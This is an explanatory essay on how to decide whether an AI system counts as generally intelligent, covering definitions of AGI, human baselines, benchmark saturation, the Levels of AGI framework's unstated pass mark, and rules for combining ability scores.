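# Benchmark pass marks for declaring an AI system generally intelligent, and the failures that tests miss

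## What a declaration of general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. These include reading, calculating, planning, holding a conversation and learning new skills, but not physical work. For most of the field's history, each AI system did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. An AGI would have no single job, which makes it difficult to test. However many tasks testers try, there will always be others they have not tried. Someone who wants to declare that a system is an AGI therefore has to choose the tasks, decide how well the system must do on each and how many it must pass, and make some assumption about the tasks left untested.

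### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about future wars. It described machines that would equal or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Gubrud did not require such machines to be conscious or to resemble a brain. He cared whether they could run a mine, fly an airplane or plan a battle in place of a person.

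The name reached AI researchers separately. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls thinking that title too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Accounts differ slightly. Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 2001. Peter Voss, who was also pursuing human-level AI, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together.

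Goertzel was never quite happy with the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will handle some kinds of problem better than others. If he is right, calling a system "general" always involves a judgement about how much unevenness to tolerate.

### What different definitions count

Legg and Goertzel defined AGI by the cognitive tasks that people can do. In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg, compared nine definitions of AGI or something close to it. They pointed out that the cognitive-task definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

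OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value gives testers something to measure, but Morris and colleagues saw two problems with it. Some things that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system might also be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing, and economic statistics would miss that ability. More recently, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity but did not define AGI.

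François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by counting tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, meaning how much ability a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. Chollet argued that a person who plays chess well must have learned it, probably using abilities that would help them learn much else, while a chess program's strength may reflect only its programmers' work on chess. With enough training data, a developer can reach nearly any level of skill at a known task, so a long list of passed tasks might show a great deal of preparation and not much intelligence. Chollet built a set of abstract puzzles, ARC, to measure learning more directly.

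Another group of definitions borrows from the psychology of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten broad abilities, including working memory, on-the-spot reasoning and the processing of sounds, and tests each with tasks adapted from tests psychologists give to people. The paper states that the result measures human-level thinking and does not predict how much work a system will automate. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind have their own list of ten abilities, including metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and propose reporting how the system ranks among people on each.

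The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check one claim against the main families of definitions. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on ability profiles or learning efficiency. Under the economic definition, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. Still, the disagreement does not depend on the scoring. Learning efficiency and paid work are different things, so more data about the system will not resolve a disagreement between someone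 who measures one and someone who measures the other. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its model Astra might be AGI, Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed that AGI had arrived years before by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

### Benchmarks, baselines, harnesses and saturation

Most of the evidence in these disputes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple benchmark might have a thousand photographs, each with a question ("is the cup to the left of the plate?") and a correct answer. The score would be the share of questions a model answers correctly. Everyone is given the same tasks, so their scores can be compared.

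A score of 75% means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. That baseline depends on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 960 questions about images to 153 people, each of whom worked under four viewing conditions. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and got the question only afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 scored higher than people did in the 80-millisecond condition, but only six scored higher than people did in the untimed one.

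Published baselines rarely include enough detail for a reader to tell which of these comparisons is being made. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one of the rest stated a time limit. The published human score on V*, which involves finding small details in large pictures, is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best, though they were tested on a sample of the items and could not zoom in.

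The choice of people to compare a system with matters as much as the test conditions. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing would be compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. On some tasks, these groups perform very differently. Most adults cannot program, so a system that writes a few working lines of code would beat the typical adult but do far worse than the typical programmer.

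Testers also have to decide exactly what they are testing, because a model usually runs inside a harness, the software that determines what it can remember during a test and which tools it can use. Burnell and colleagues compare this to giving a person a calculator, which raises the person's arithmetic scores but leaves it unclear whether they have become any better at arithmetic. In their other example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching once the system can use the internet. They would evaluate the whole system, including the harness, and give the people in the baseline the same tools. That seems fair, but it means that the same model can pass a task in one harness and fail it in another.

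Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the state in which leading systems all score close to the maximum, so that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured the loss of separation on 60 language benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the uncertainty in their scores. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model gets 95% right and the fifth gets 93%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 100, as the effective size of the test. The standard error of the gap is then

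√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.93 × 0.07/100) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. The gap of two points is about 0.6 standard errors. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap in standard errors, and it comes to 0.70 in this case, just enough for them to label the benchmark highly saturated.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, but that count depends on how many questions the formula uses. With all 10,000 questions, the same two-point gap would be about six standard errors and the index practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full question counts, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The index also rises whenever the top models' scores bunch together, even if those scores are low, so a high index doesn't mean that models have mastered the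 task.

### The performance bar and the pass mark

People who argue about whether a system is "good enough" to be an AGI often confuse two thresholds. The performance bar is how well a system must do on one task to pass it, for instance as well as the median skilled adult. The pass mark is the share of tested tasks the system must pass to be declared generally intelligent. "Ninety percent" could mean beating 90% of skilled people on a task or passing 90% of the tasks.

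OpenAI's Charter includes both thresholds. "Outperform humans" is a performance bar but doesn't specify which humans. "Most economically valuable work" is a pass mark, which is low if "most" just means more than half.

An invented example shows how much depends on the two choices. Suppose testers try a system on ten tasks and compare it, for each task, with adults who have the relevant skill. It scores at the 97th, 95th, 93rd, 91st, 86th, 74th, 66th and 58th percentiles on eight of them. It scores at the 43rd percentile on learning a board game from its rulebook and at the 12th on recalling what a colleague asked for last week.

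| Performance bar | Tasks passed | Verdict if the pass mark is 75% | Verdict if the pass mark is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40th percentile | 9 of 10 | AGI | AGI |
| 50th percentile | 8 of 10 | AGI | not AGI |
| 90th percentile | 4 of 10 | not AGI | not AGI |

The system is the same in every cell. With the bar at the median, it passes when the pass mark is 75% but fails when it is 90%. Lowering the bar to the 40th percentile lets it pass at 90%. A change in the human baseline can also reverse the result, even if the stated threshold stays the same. A model that answers 75% of the HumanVQA questions correctly passes if the bar is people's average after a glimpse, but fails if the bar is their average when they know the question and have time to look. A pass mark is therefore close to meaningless unless it comes with a performance bar, a group of people and a set of test conditions.

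### Breadth, depth and the tasks nobody has tried

According to Morris and colleagues, these thresholds measure depth and breadth. Depth, or performance, is how well a system does on a task compared with people. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks on which it reaches the performance bar. A pocket calculator has great depth at arithmetic and almost no breadth. Musser cites early language models as the opposite case, because they could barely put a sentence together but people could ask them about nearly anything.

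Breadth and depth are independent concepts, but measured breadth depends on the depth required, because a tester has to set a performance bar before counting the tasks that clear it. The invented system above has a breadth of eight tasks with the bar at the median and four with the bar at the 90th percentile.

Both counts also cover only the ten tasks in the test. Morris and colleagues use the term "unprobed failures" for tasks or inputs that a system would fail but that nobody has tried. These may be whole tasks that the testers left out, such as negotiating a lease, or particular inputs within a task that the system has passed. For example, a translation system with excellent scores on news articles might garble recipes.

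Nobody can write down the full list of tasks, however diligent they are. One reason is that tasks vary in too many ways. With twenty purposes, twenty kinds of reader, twenty languages, twenty tones and twenty awkward facts to include or leave out, there are 3.2 million different letters to write, and a system could handle most of them and still fail on some odd combination. New tasks also keep appearing, as people take on work that their grandparents could not have described. A deeper reason comes from Chollet, who describes generality as adaptation to "unknown unknowns", situations that neither the system nor its developers foresaw. If developers had a complete list, they could prepare the system for every entry, and a perfect score would no longer be evidence of that kind of adaptability. Morris and colleagues accept that the list is impossible to complete, and propose a "living benchmark"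 to which testers keep adding tasks.

Companies and governments may have to act on a verdict anyway. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote contracts that depended on the arrival of AGI when the term was quite undefined, as the technology writer M.G. Siegler notes. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition can change company valuations and hasten or delay regulation. Forecasts also depend on the wording. In one expert survey that he cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers is 2047, but the full automation of labour does not reach a 50% chance until 2116. Public trust is also at risk because, according to Musser, talk of AGI has already steered trillions of dollars of investment and stoked fears that machines will displace people.

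## The Levels of AGI framework and the pass rate it declined to set

Morris and colleagues wanted to rate AI systems instead of asking whether each one is an AGI. Their framework, first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025, rates depth and breadth separately. They modeled it on the standard levels of driving automation, which they credit with clarifying discussion of self-driving cars. Google DeepMind still builds on the framework, and Burnell and colleagues present their 2026 list of ten abilities as a follow-up. To be rated as general, a system must perform well on "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues chose not to say how many that is.

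### The grid of levels

The framework is a grid with columns for narrow and general systems and rows for levels of performance. A narrow system handles one or more clearly defined tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Level 2 and above are defined by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance needed | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
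|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), DALL-E 2 (images) | none |
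| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | none |

Early versions of the paper used the name "Virtuoso" for Level 4.

A general system gets the highest level whose performance standard it meets on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were at the Competent level for short essays and simple code but still at the Emerging level for most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so the overall rating was Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish each model's full mix of levels.

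Even the lowest rating for a general AI system has "AGI" in its name, so someone who asks whether a system is an AGI has to say which level they mean. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI comes closest to what most earlier writers had in mind. They place OpenAI's definition, which emphasises replacing labour, at Level 4. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs, a view that Morris and colleagues place at Level 1.

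In "Levels of AGI", failures on particular inputs can limit a system's rating even within a single task. The paper gives DALL-E 2 a narrow rating of Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but no higher because it also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. The paper adds that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that got the best out of it.

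All these placements date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues called them approximate even then because no standard benchmark existed. Some are clearly out of date. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd wrote that by early 2026 models were at expert level on coding jobs lasting several hours and on mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. He still found them worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days and at learning from experience over longer periods. He therefore agreed with the 2025 revision of the paper that no system had reached Competent AGI. Developers have released stronger models since then, so his assessment is dated too. Google DeepMind still described AGI as close rather than already here in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

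### Six principles

Morris and colleagues derived six principles from the nine definitions they compared. Two of these shaped the grid by requiring a definition to cover both generality and performance and to describe stages instead of a single endpoint. The other four concern what to test and how.

Testers should look at what a system can do and ignore how it does it. Under this principle, an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) argues that results alone can mislead. It cites an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two often reached the same classification, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to hold back or lower their confidence, while the models tended to give confident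 answers. That is a good reason to distrust a test that records only the final answer. It is a weaker argument against defining AGI by capabilities, because overconfidence is also something a system does, and a test that asked for confidence ratings could detect it.

Morris and colleagues say the tasks should be cognitive or metacognitive. They require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. Being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but it is optional.

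"Levels of AGI" also holds that demonstrating that a system can do a job is enough, even if nobody has put it to work. This avoids the problem the paper found in economic definitions, but it makes the rating depend more on the test. A developer can claim a rating before ordinary use has exposed the system to requests that no tester thought of.

The last of the four is ecological validity, which means that test tasks should resemble things people value doing in real life, even when these are harder to score than a multiple-choice exam. Morris and colleagues include social and artistic value as well as economic value. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind research on AGI, lists their account among those that start from a seemingly neutral goal, such as a common language for comparing models. It is right to doubt this neutrality, because someone has to decide which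 tasks people value, and a benchmark full of legal and financial work would favour different systems from one full of teaching and caring for relatives.

### The argument about testing

Morris and colleagues then ask how anyone could establish that a system is general. They leave open which tasks belong in the benchmark, what proportion a system must master, and whether it must always pass certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones. They do not propose a benchmark, because they think the job is too complex and needs contributions from many organisations and disciplines. The steps below set out their argument about how such a benchmark would work.

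1. Because nobody can list every task, the benchmark must be a living one, with a procedure for proposing and agreeing on new tasks.
2. To show that a system is not an AGI at a given level, testers need only find several tasks that people can typically do and that the system cannot do adequately.
3. If a system passes the majority of the benchmark at that level, including tasks that testers have added, people can assume for practical purposes that it is general at that level.
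4. The system might still fail some test that nobody has tried. At some point, however, such unprobed failures become "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant".
5. The required share of passes will be very high but probably not 100%. Broad but imperfect ability can still have a large impact, and individual people are inconsistent across tasks too, yet remain generally intelligent.

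The fifth step comes from a footnote in which Morris and colleagues "hesitate to specify the precise number or percentage". They mention requiring a system to pass at least 90% of the benchmark only as an example of the kind of rule they are not adopting. They call the right proportion an open research question.

"Levels of AGI" had some reason not to set a pass rate, since no one could apply a standard of 90% to an unwritten list of tasks. Without a number, though, the amount of failure allowed depends on the other steps, which imply different amounts.

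### Do the steps fit together?

Morris and colleagues allow for some failures by writing "several tasks" in their definition of AGI, and they attach the footnote about percentages to that phrase. If the definition required an AGI to do all the tasks that people can typically do, a single failure would seem to refute a claim of general intelligence.

The trouble is that "several" is a count, while a pass mark is a share. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, the pass mark is a share m, and k failures are enough to refute the rating. A system that only just passes has (1 − m)N failures. If k is no larger than that, the same results both earn the rating and refute it, so a consistent rule needs

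k > (1 − m)N.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a bare majority is 51 passes, so refuting the rating would take at least 50 failures, which nobody would call "several". It would take 11 failures with a pass mark of 90%, six with 95%, and four with 97%. The ordinary meaning of "several" therefore points to a mark somewhere in the nineties. That fits the footnote's "very high percentage" but not the main text's "majority", which was probably loose wording.

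Even on that reading, a fixed limit on the number of failures becomes stricter than a fixed pass rate as the benchmark grows. A system that fails one task in every twenty fails five out of 100 and 50 out of 1,000, and it meets a 95% mark both times. If six failures are enough to refute the rating, the system keeps its rating on the small benchmark and loses it on the large one, although it is no worse than before. To apply the same six-failure rule to 1,000 tasks, testers would have to demand a pass rate of 99.5%. A living benchmark is supposed to grow, so testers who use it would need to choose between counting failures and measuring their share.

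They could also treat "several" as shorthand for "more than the pass mark allows". That would remove the contradiction, but step 2 would then add nothing, because refuting a rating would mean showing that the system had missed the pass mark. Alternatively, step 2 could describe a separate veto, under which failing a few very ordinary tasks disqualifies a system whatever its total score. Morris and colleagues seem open to that when they ask whether a system must always pass some tasks, but they don't answer the question.

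Such a veto would depend heavily on the words "typically" and "adequately". Suppose a system cannot read an architect's drawings or remember what a colleague said last week. Most adults need training to read the drawings, but nearly all can remember the conversation, so only the memory failure concerns a task that people can typically do. Yet the grid compares systems with skilled adults, which for reading drawings would mean architects and builders. If "people" in step 2 means people in general, many failures that lower a system's rating can never refute the claim that it is generally intelligent. If "people" means those with the relevant skill, "typically" excludes hardly any tasks.

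"Adequately" must mean reaching the performance bar of the level in question, or step 2 would have no connection to the levels. But then very different results count as failures. A system that writes condolence letters at the 45th percentile of skilled writers fails at the Competent level, and so does a system that cannot write them at all. Few people would say that the first system "cannot" write a condolence letter. The argument sounds convincing because readers imagine a system that is completely unable to do something ordinary, but the rule would also count near misses at specialised work.

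### Failures that testers already know about

Step 4 gives a reason to disregard only the failures that tests have not probed. A system with a 93% pass rate also has failures that testers have found, and that reason does not apply to them. Somebody considered the failed tasks worth including in the benchmark, and under the principle of ecological validity they should resemble things that people value. A pass mark therefore allows a system to fail at tasks that were chosen for their importance.

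Step 5 gives a separate excuse for them: people are uneven too. This comparison justifies more unevenness than Morris and colleagues need. An adult who has learned the skills behind 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and is average at each, would reach the Competent bar on about 15 of them, because that bar is the median among people who have the skill. Almost nobody would reach it on a majority of tasks, let alone 90%, if the benchmark included translation, programming, accounting and music. If people this uneven are generally intelligent, then general intelligence is compatible with a pass rate far below "very high". Human unevenness is a reason not to demand 100%, but it doesn't support any particular number.

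To move from step 3 to step 4, Morris and colleagues must also assume that testers would probably have found any ordinary failure by the time a system has passed most of the benchmark. They do not state this premise, and whether it holds depends on who chooses the tasks. Aguilera Briones objects that under performance-based definitions, the party making the claim chooses the tasks and can thereby engineer the verdict. He writes that such definitions have never required a system to face a task that its designers had not anticipated. The requirement to include tasks added by testers partly answers this objection, but it would do so better if Morris and colleagues had said who the testers are and how far the developer may influence them.

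### Ninety-three tasks out of a hundred

The choice of pass mark can move a system by two levels. Suppose a system takes a benchmark of 100 tasks and does at least as well as an unskilled person on all of them. It reaches the median of skilled adults on 93 tasks and the 90th percentile on 71 of those.

| Pass mark | Competent bar (93 passed) | Expert bar (71 passed) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | met | met | Expert AGI |
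| 90% | met | not met | Competent AGI |
| 95% | not met | not met | Emerging AGI |

If "majority" is taken literally, this system is an Expert AGI. Under the 90% rule from the footnote, it is a Competent AGI, the level Morris and colleagues consider closest to what most people mean by AGI. Under a 95% rule, it falls two tasks short and gets the same rating as the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

If testers now add 20 tasks, as the living benchmark requires, the system needs 108 passes out of 120 to stay at 90%. It must therefore reach the median on at least 15 of the new tasks. If it manages 13, its pass rate falls to about 88% and it loses the Competent rating. It could not reach a 95% mark even by passing all 20, since 113 out of 120 is only 94%. Because the rating can change while the system stays the same, a rating from a living benchmark needs a date and a version of the task list.

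The steps also conflict for the seven original failures. Seven is "several" in ordinary English, so step 2 suggests that the system is not a Competent AGI, at least if people can typically do those tasks. Under the 90% rule, the system qualifies. Someone could therefore cite the footnote to announce an AGI, and a critic could dispute the claim by citing the sentence the footnote is attached to.

### Whose performance sets the bar

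The meaning of a 93% pass rate also depends on which people testers compare the system with. In 2023, Legg defined AGI on social media as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. His post sets a lower performance bar than the paper he co-wrote, because it compares a system with typical people instead of skilled ones, but a higher pass mark, because "virtually all" is stricter than "most".

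The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Legg's definition set the performance bar far too low, and compared it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, he wrote, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, because a calculator should be right every time. He preferred a definition he had offered about 18 months earlier, which asked for flexibility and generality, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. He had also proposed five tests in a bet he offered to Elon Musk. Ordinary people could do three of them: understand a film, understand a novel, and cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The other two, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and turning mathematical proofs into symbolic form, required expertise. According to Marcus, nobody at the time thought it unreasonable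 to include them.

Each side accused the other of changing the standard. In the same post, Legg replied that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans would not pass it, and that this only showed how much progress there had been.

Marcus makes two complaints with his calculator example. The first is that the comparison group is too weak, which the Competent level already addresses by using skilled adults. The second is about reliability, which percentiles address only partly. If skilled people get one calculation in ten wrong, a program that gets one in eleven wrong is above their median but still useless as a calculator. Morris and colleagues agree that a language model does not yet perform well enough if its code or mathematics is not reliably correct. But their levels measure reliability only against people, who are a poor standard for some tasks.

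Todd defends comparing AI with skilled people because employers do not hire at random. A system that beats a randomly chosen person may still be unable to do the job. This is a good argument if the point of declaring an AGI is to warn that machines could replace workers. It has less force for Legg's definition, which is about matching what an ordinary mind can do. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the comparison, who would usually beat a typical person on an academic test but lose to a specialist at the specialist's own job.

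Because the framework compares a system with skilled adults, the comparison group changes with every task. The system competes with translators at translation and with accountants at accounting. No individual could match the median of all these groups, so the standard for a Competent AGI is more like a workforce than a person. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the definition by Morris and colleagues as "not feasible", arguing that no system with finite resources could be strong at such a vast set of tasks. The objection would be stronger if the framework required every task, but it requires only "most", so whether the standard is attainable depends partly on the number that Morris and colleagues left out. It also depends on how much the tasks have in common, since a system that can read and reason well does not have to learn translation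 and accounting from scratch.

The group of skilled adults needs a boundary as well. Suppose 1,000 adults know the rules of chess, and 200 of them are club players who are all better than the other 800. A program that beats 850 of the 1,000 is at the 85th percentile of people who know the rules. It beats only 50 of the 200 club players, so it is at the 25th percentile of that group. The program is therefore Competent if being skilled means knowing the rules, but falls short if it means playing at a club. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from problems of this sort that "human-level" has no well-defined meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them. That conclusion is fair when someone uses the phrase without explanation. Testers can still name a group and measure it, but as the paper makes clear,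 they cannot claim that their choice is the only correct one.

Testers also have to decide which tools the people in the comparison may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open, but they would rather compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none, because the driver with aids is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, an accountant could use a spreadsheet. The standard rises as people's tools improve, so a system could lose a rating because people now have better software.

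### Degrees of generality

The grid has five levels of AI performance but only two categories of generality, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel consider this too coarse because they think generality comes in degrees and forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five grades of generality for AI agents, meaning systems that act with some independence in pursuit of a goal, plus a grade G.0 for systems that cannot perform any task.

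| Grade | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that call for different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks in all domains | none |

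The criticism applies more to the grid than to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, but they lost that information when they sorted systems into two columns. The grid classes both a program that only plays Go and a car that handles traffic, route planning and obstacles as narrow, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can distinguish between them.

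Their grades are less helpful in the range where people argue about AGI. G.4 begins at a majority of domains and G.5 requires all of them, so an agent that handles 51 domains out of 100 gets the same grade as one that handles 99. Pass marks of 90% and 95%, which people argue over, both fall within G.4. The grades also have no percentiles or other stated performance bar. An agent must "successfully operate" in a domain, and two testers could easily disagree about whether it does.

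*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) repeats the objection that the grid makes generality binary. But alongside the grades from G.1 to G.5, it also presents the levels from Emerging to Superhuman as gradations of generality. Those levels measure depth, so an Expert system may handle exactly the same range of tasks as a Competent one and do them better.

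## Breadth and depth: how scores are combined

Testers who measure a system on ten abilities must combine ten scores into one verdict. Their method can decide whether the system counts as generally intelligent, because AI systems tend to have jagged profiles, meaning that they are very strong at some things and weak at others that seem similar or easier. The method would hardly matter if a system were equally good at everything.

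### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

Designers of school and professional exams faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Under a compensatory rule, a strong result in one part can make up for a weak result in another. The Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers, works this way. Examiners add up the scores for multiple-choice questions, essays and practical exercises, and only the total counts. Under a conjunctive rule, candidates need a minimum score in every part. American accountants must score at least 75 on each of four sections, so a 95 in auditing cannot make up for a 70 in financial reporting. Some exams combine the two rules, with a pass mark for the total and a lower minimum for each part.

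Whether a high score in one area should make up for a low score in another depends on what the certificate is for. Letting a good history grade make up for a poor one in chemistry does little harm, but someone who can't steer shouldn't get a driving licence, even if they know every road sign.

Conjunctive rules make a capable candidate more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a candidate is good enough to pass all ten parts of an exam but has a 5% chance of failing each one on the day. If these chances are independent, the candidate passes all ten only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Testers can reduce this problem for AI systems by running each test many times.

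There are also rules between the two extremes. Take a system that scores 0.95 on nine abilities and 0.10 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is

(9 × 0.95 + 0.10)/10 = 0.865.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is

(0.95⁹ × 0.10)^(1/10) ≈ 0.76.

The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals, is

10/(9/0.95 + 1/0.10) ≈ 0.51.

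The minimum is the lowest score, 0.10. Requiring the minimum to reach the pass mark is the same as a conjunctive rule that sets the same standard for every ability. The table compares this system with one that scores 0.80 on all ten abilities.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system | Generally intelligent at a pass mark of 0.75 | Generally intelligent at a pass mark of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
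| Arithmetic mean | 0.865 | 0.80 | both | uneven system only |
| Geometric mean | 0.76 | 0.80 | both | neither |
| Harmonic mean | 0.51 | 0.80 | even system only | neither |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.80 | even system only | neither |

With the ordinary average and a pass mark of 0.85, the system that does nine of the ten things well but can barely do the tenth counts as generally intelligent, while the system that does all ten fairly well does not. The result is reversed with the harmonic mean or the minimum and a pass mark of 0.75.

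The rules also reward different improvements. If the uneven system's developers raise its weak ability from 0.10 to 0.20, the arithmetic mean rises by one point on a 100-point scale, the geometric mean by about five, and the harmonic mean by about 18. Developers can therefore raise the arithmetic mean by working on whichever ability is easiest to improve, while the harmonic mean gives them a reason to work on the weakest.

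### Ten equal domains

Hendrycks and colleagues use an ordinary average of scores in ten domains. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across many people. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

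| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

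Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Typical tasks are summarising the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before and recalling a grocery list. GPT-5 could use a great deal of text within one conversation, but it retained none of it for the next.

No domain can earn more than 10 points, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for a gap anywhere else. The cap also means that the compensatory and conjunctive rules agree when the pass mark is 100, since that total requires full marks in every domain. Aguilera Briones reads the definition this way, as requiring parity with an educated adult across the whole profile. With a lower pass mark, the two rules can disagree, because a system could score 90 with no long-term memory at all.

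Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves, writing that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited it despite its high total. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the sum. They also compare an artificial mind to an engine whose weakest components limit it, however good the others are. That comparison fits the minimum much better than it fits the average they chose.

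The difference matters for forecasts. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, and the editor Laura Hiscott discuss the remaining gaps in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). The essay gives Khoja's estimate of a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the magazine later recirculated the essay, Khoja added that newer models had made him more confident. A system scoring 95 could still have only half marks for storing memories, the one gap that Khoja and Hiscott thought would need a breakthrough. They expected ordinary engineering to close the others.

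In August 2026, the project's website still listed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Hendrycks and colleagues had published none for that year's models. The paper describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so other people can do their own grading, but two graders might reach different totals for the same model.

They would also have to decide how to treat workarounds. A model with no lasting memory can reread a very long record of earlier conversations, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They have good practical reasons. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, for instance, and breaks down on work that builds up over weeks. But people use notebooks and libraries too. If a system with well-organised notes could do the month-long job, it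 would be strange to mark it down because the notes were outside the model.

In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Brett Reynolds objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing cannot build on experience, so the two weaknesses should not lower the score equally. He proposes weighting each domain by how central it is to intelligence, judged partly by how closely it tracks general ability in people. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

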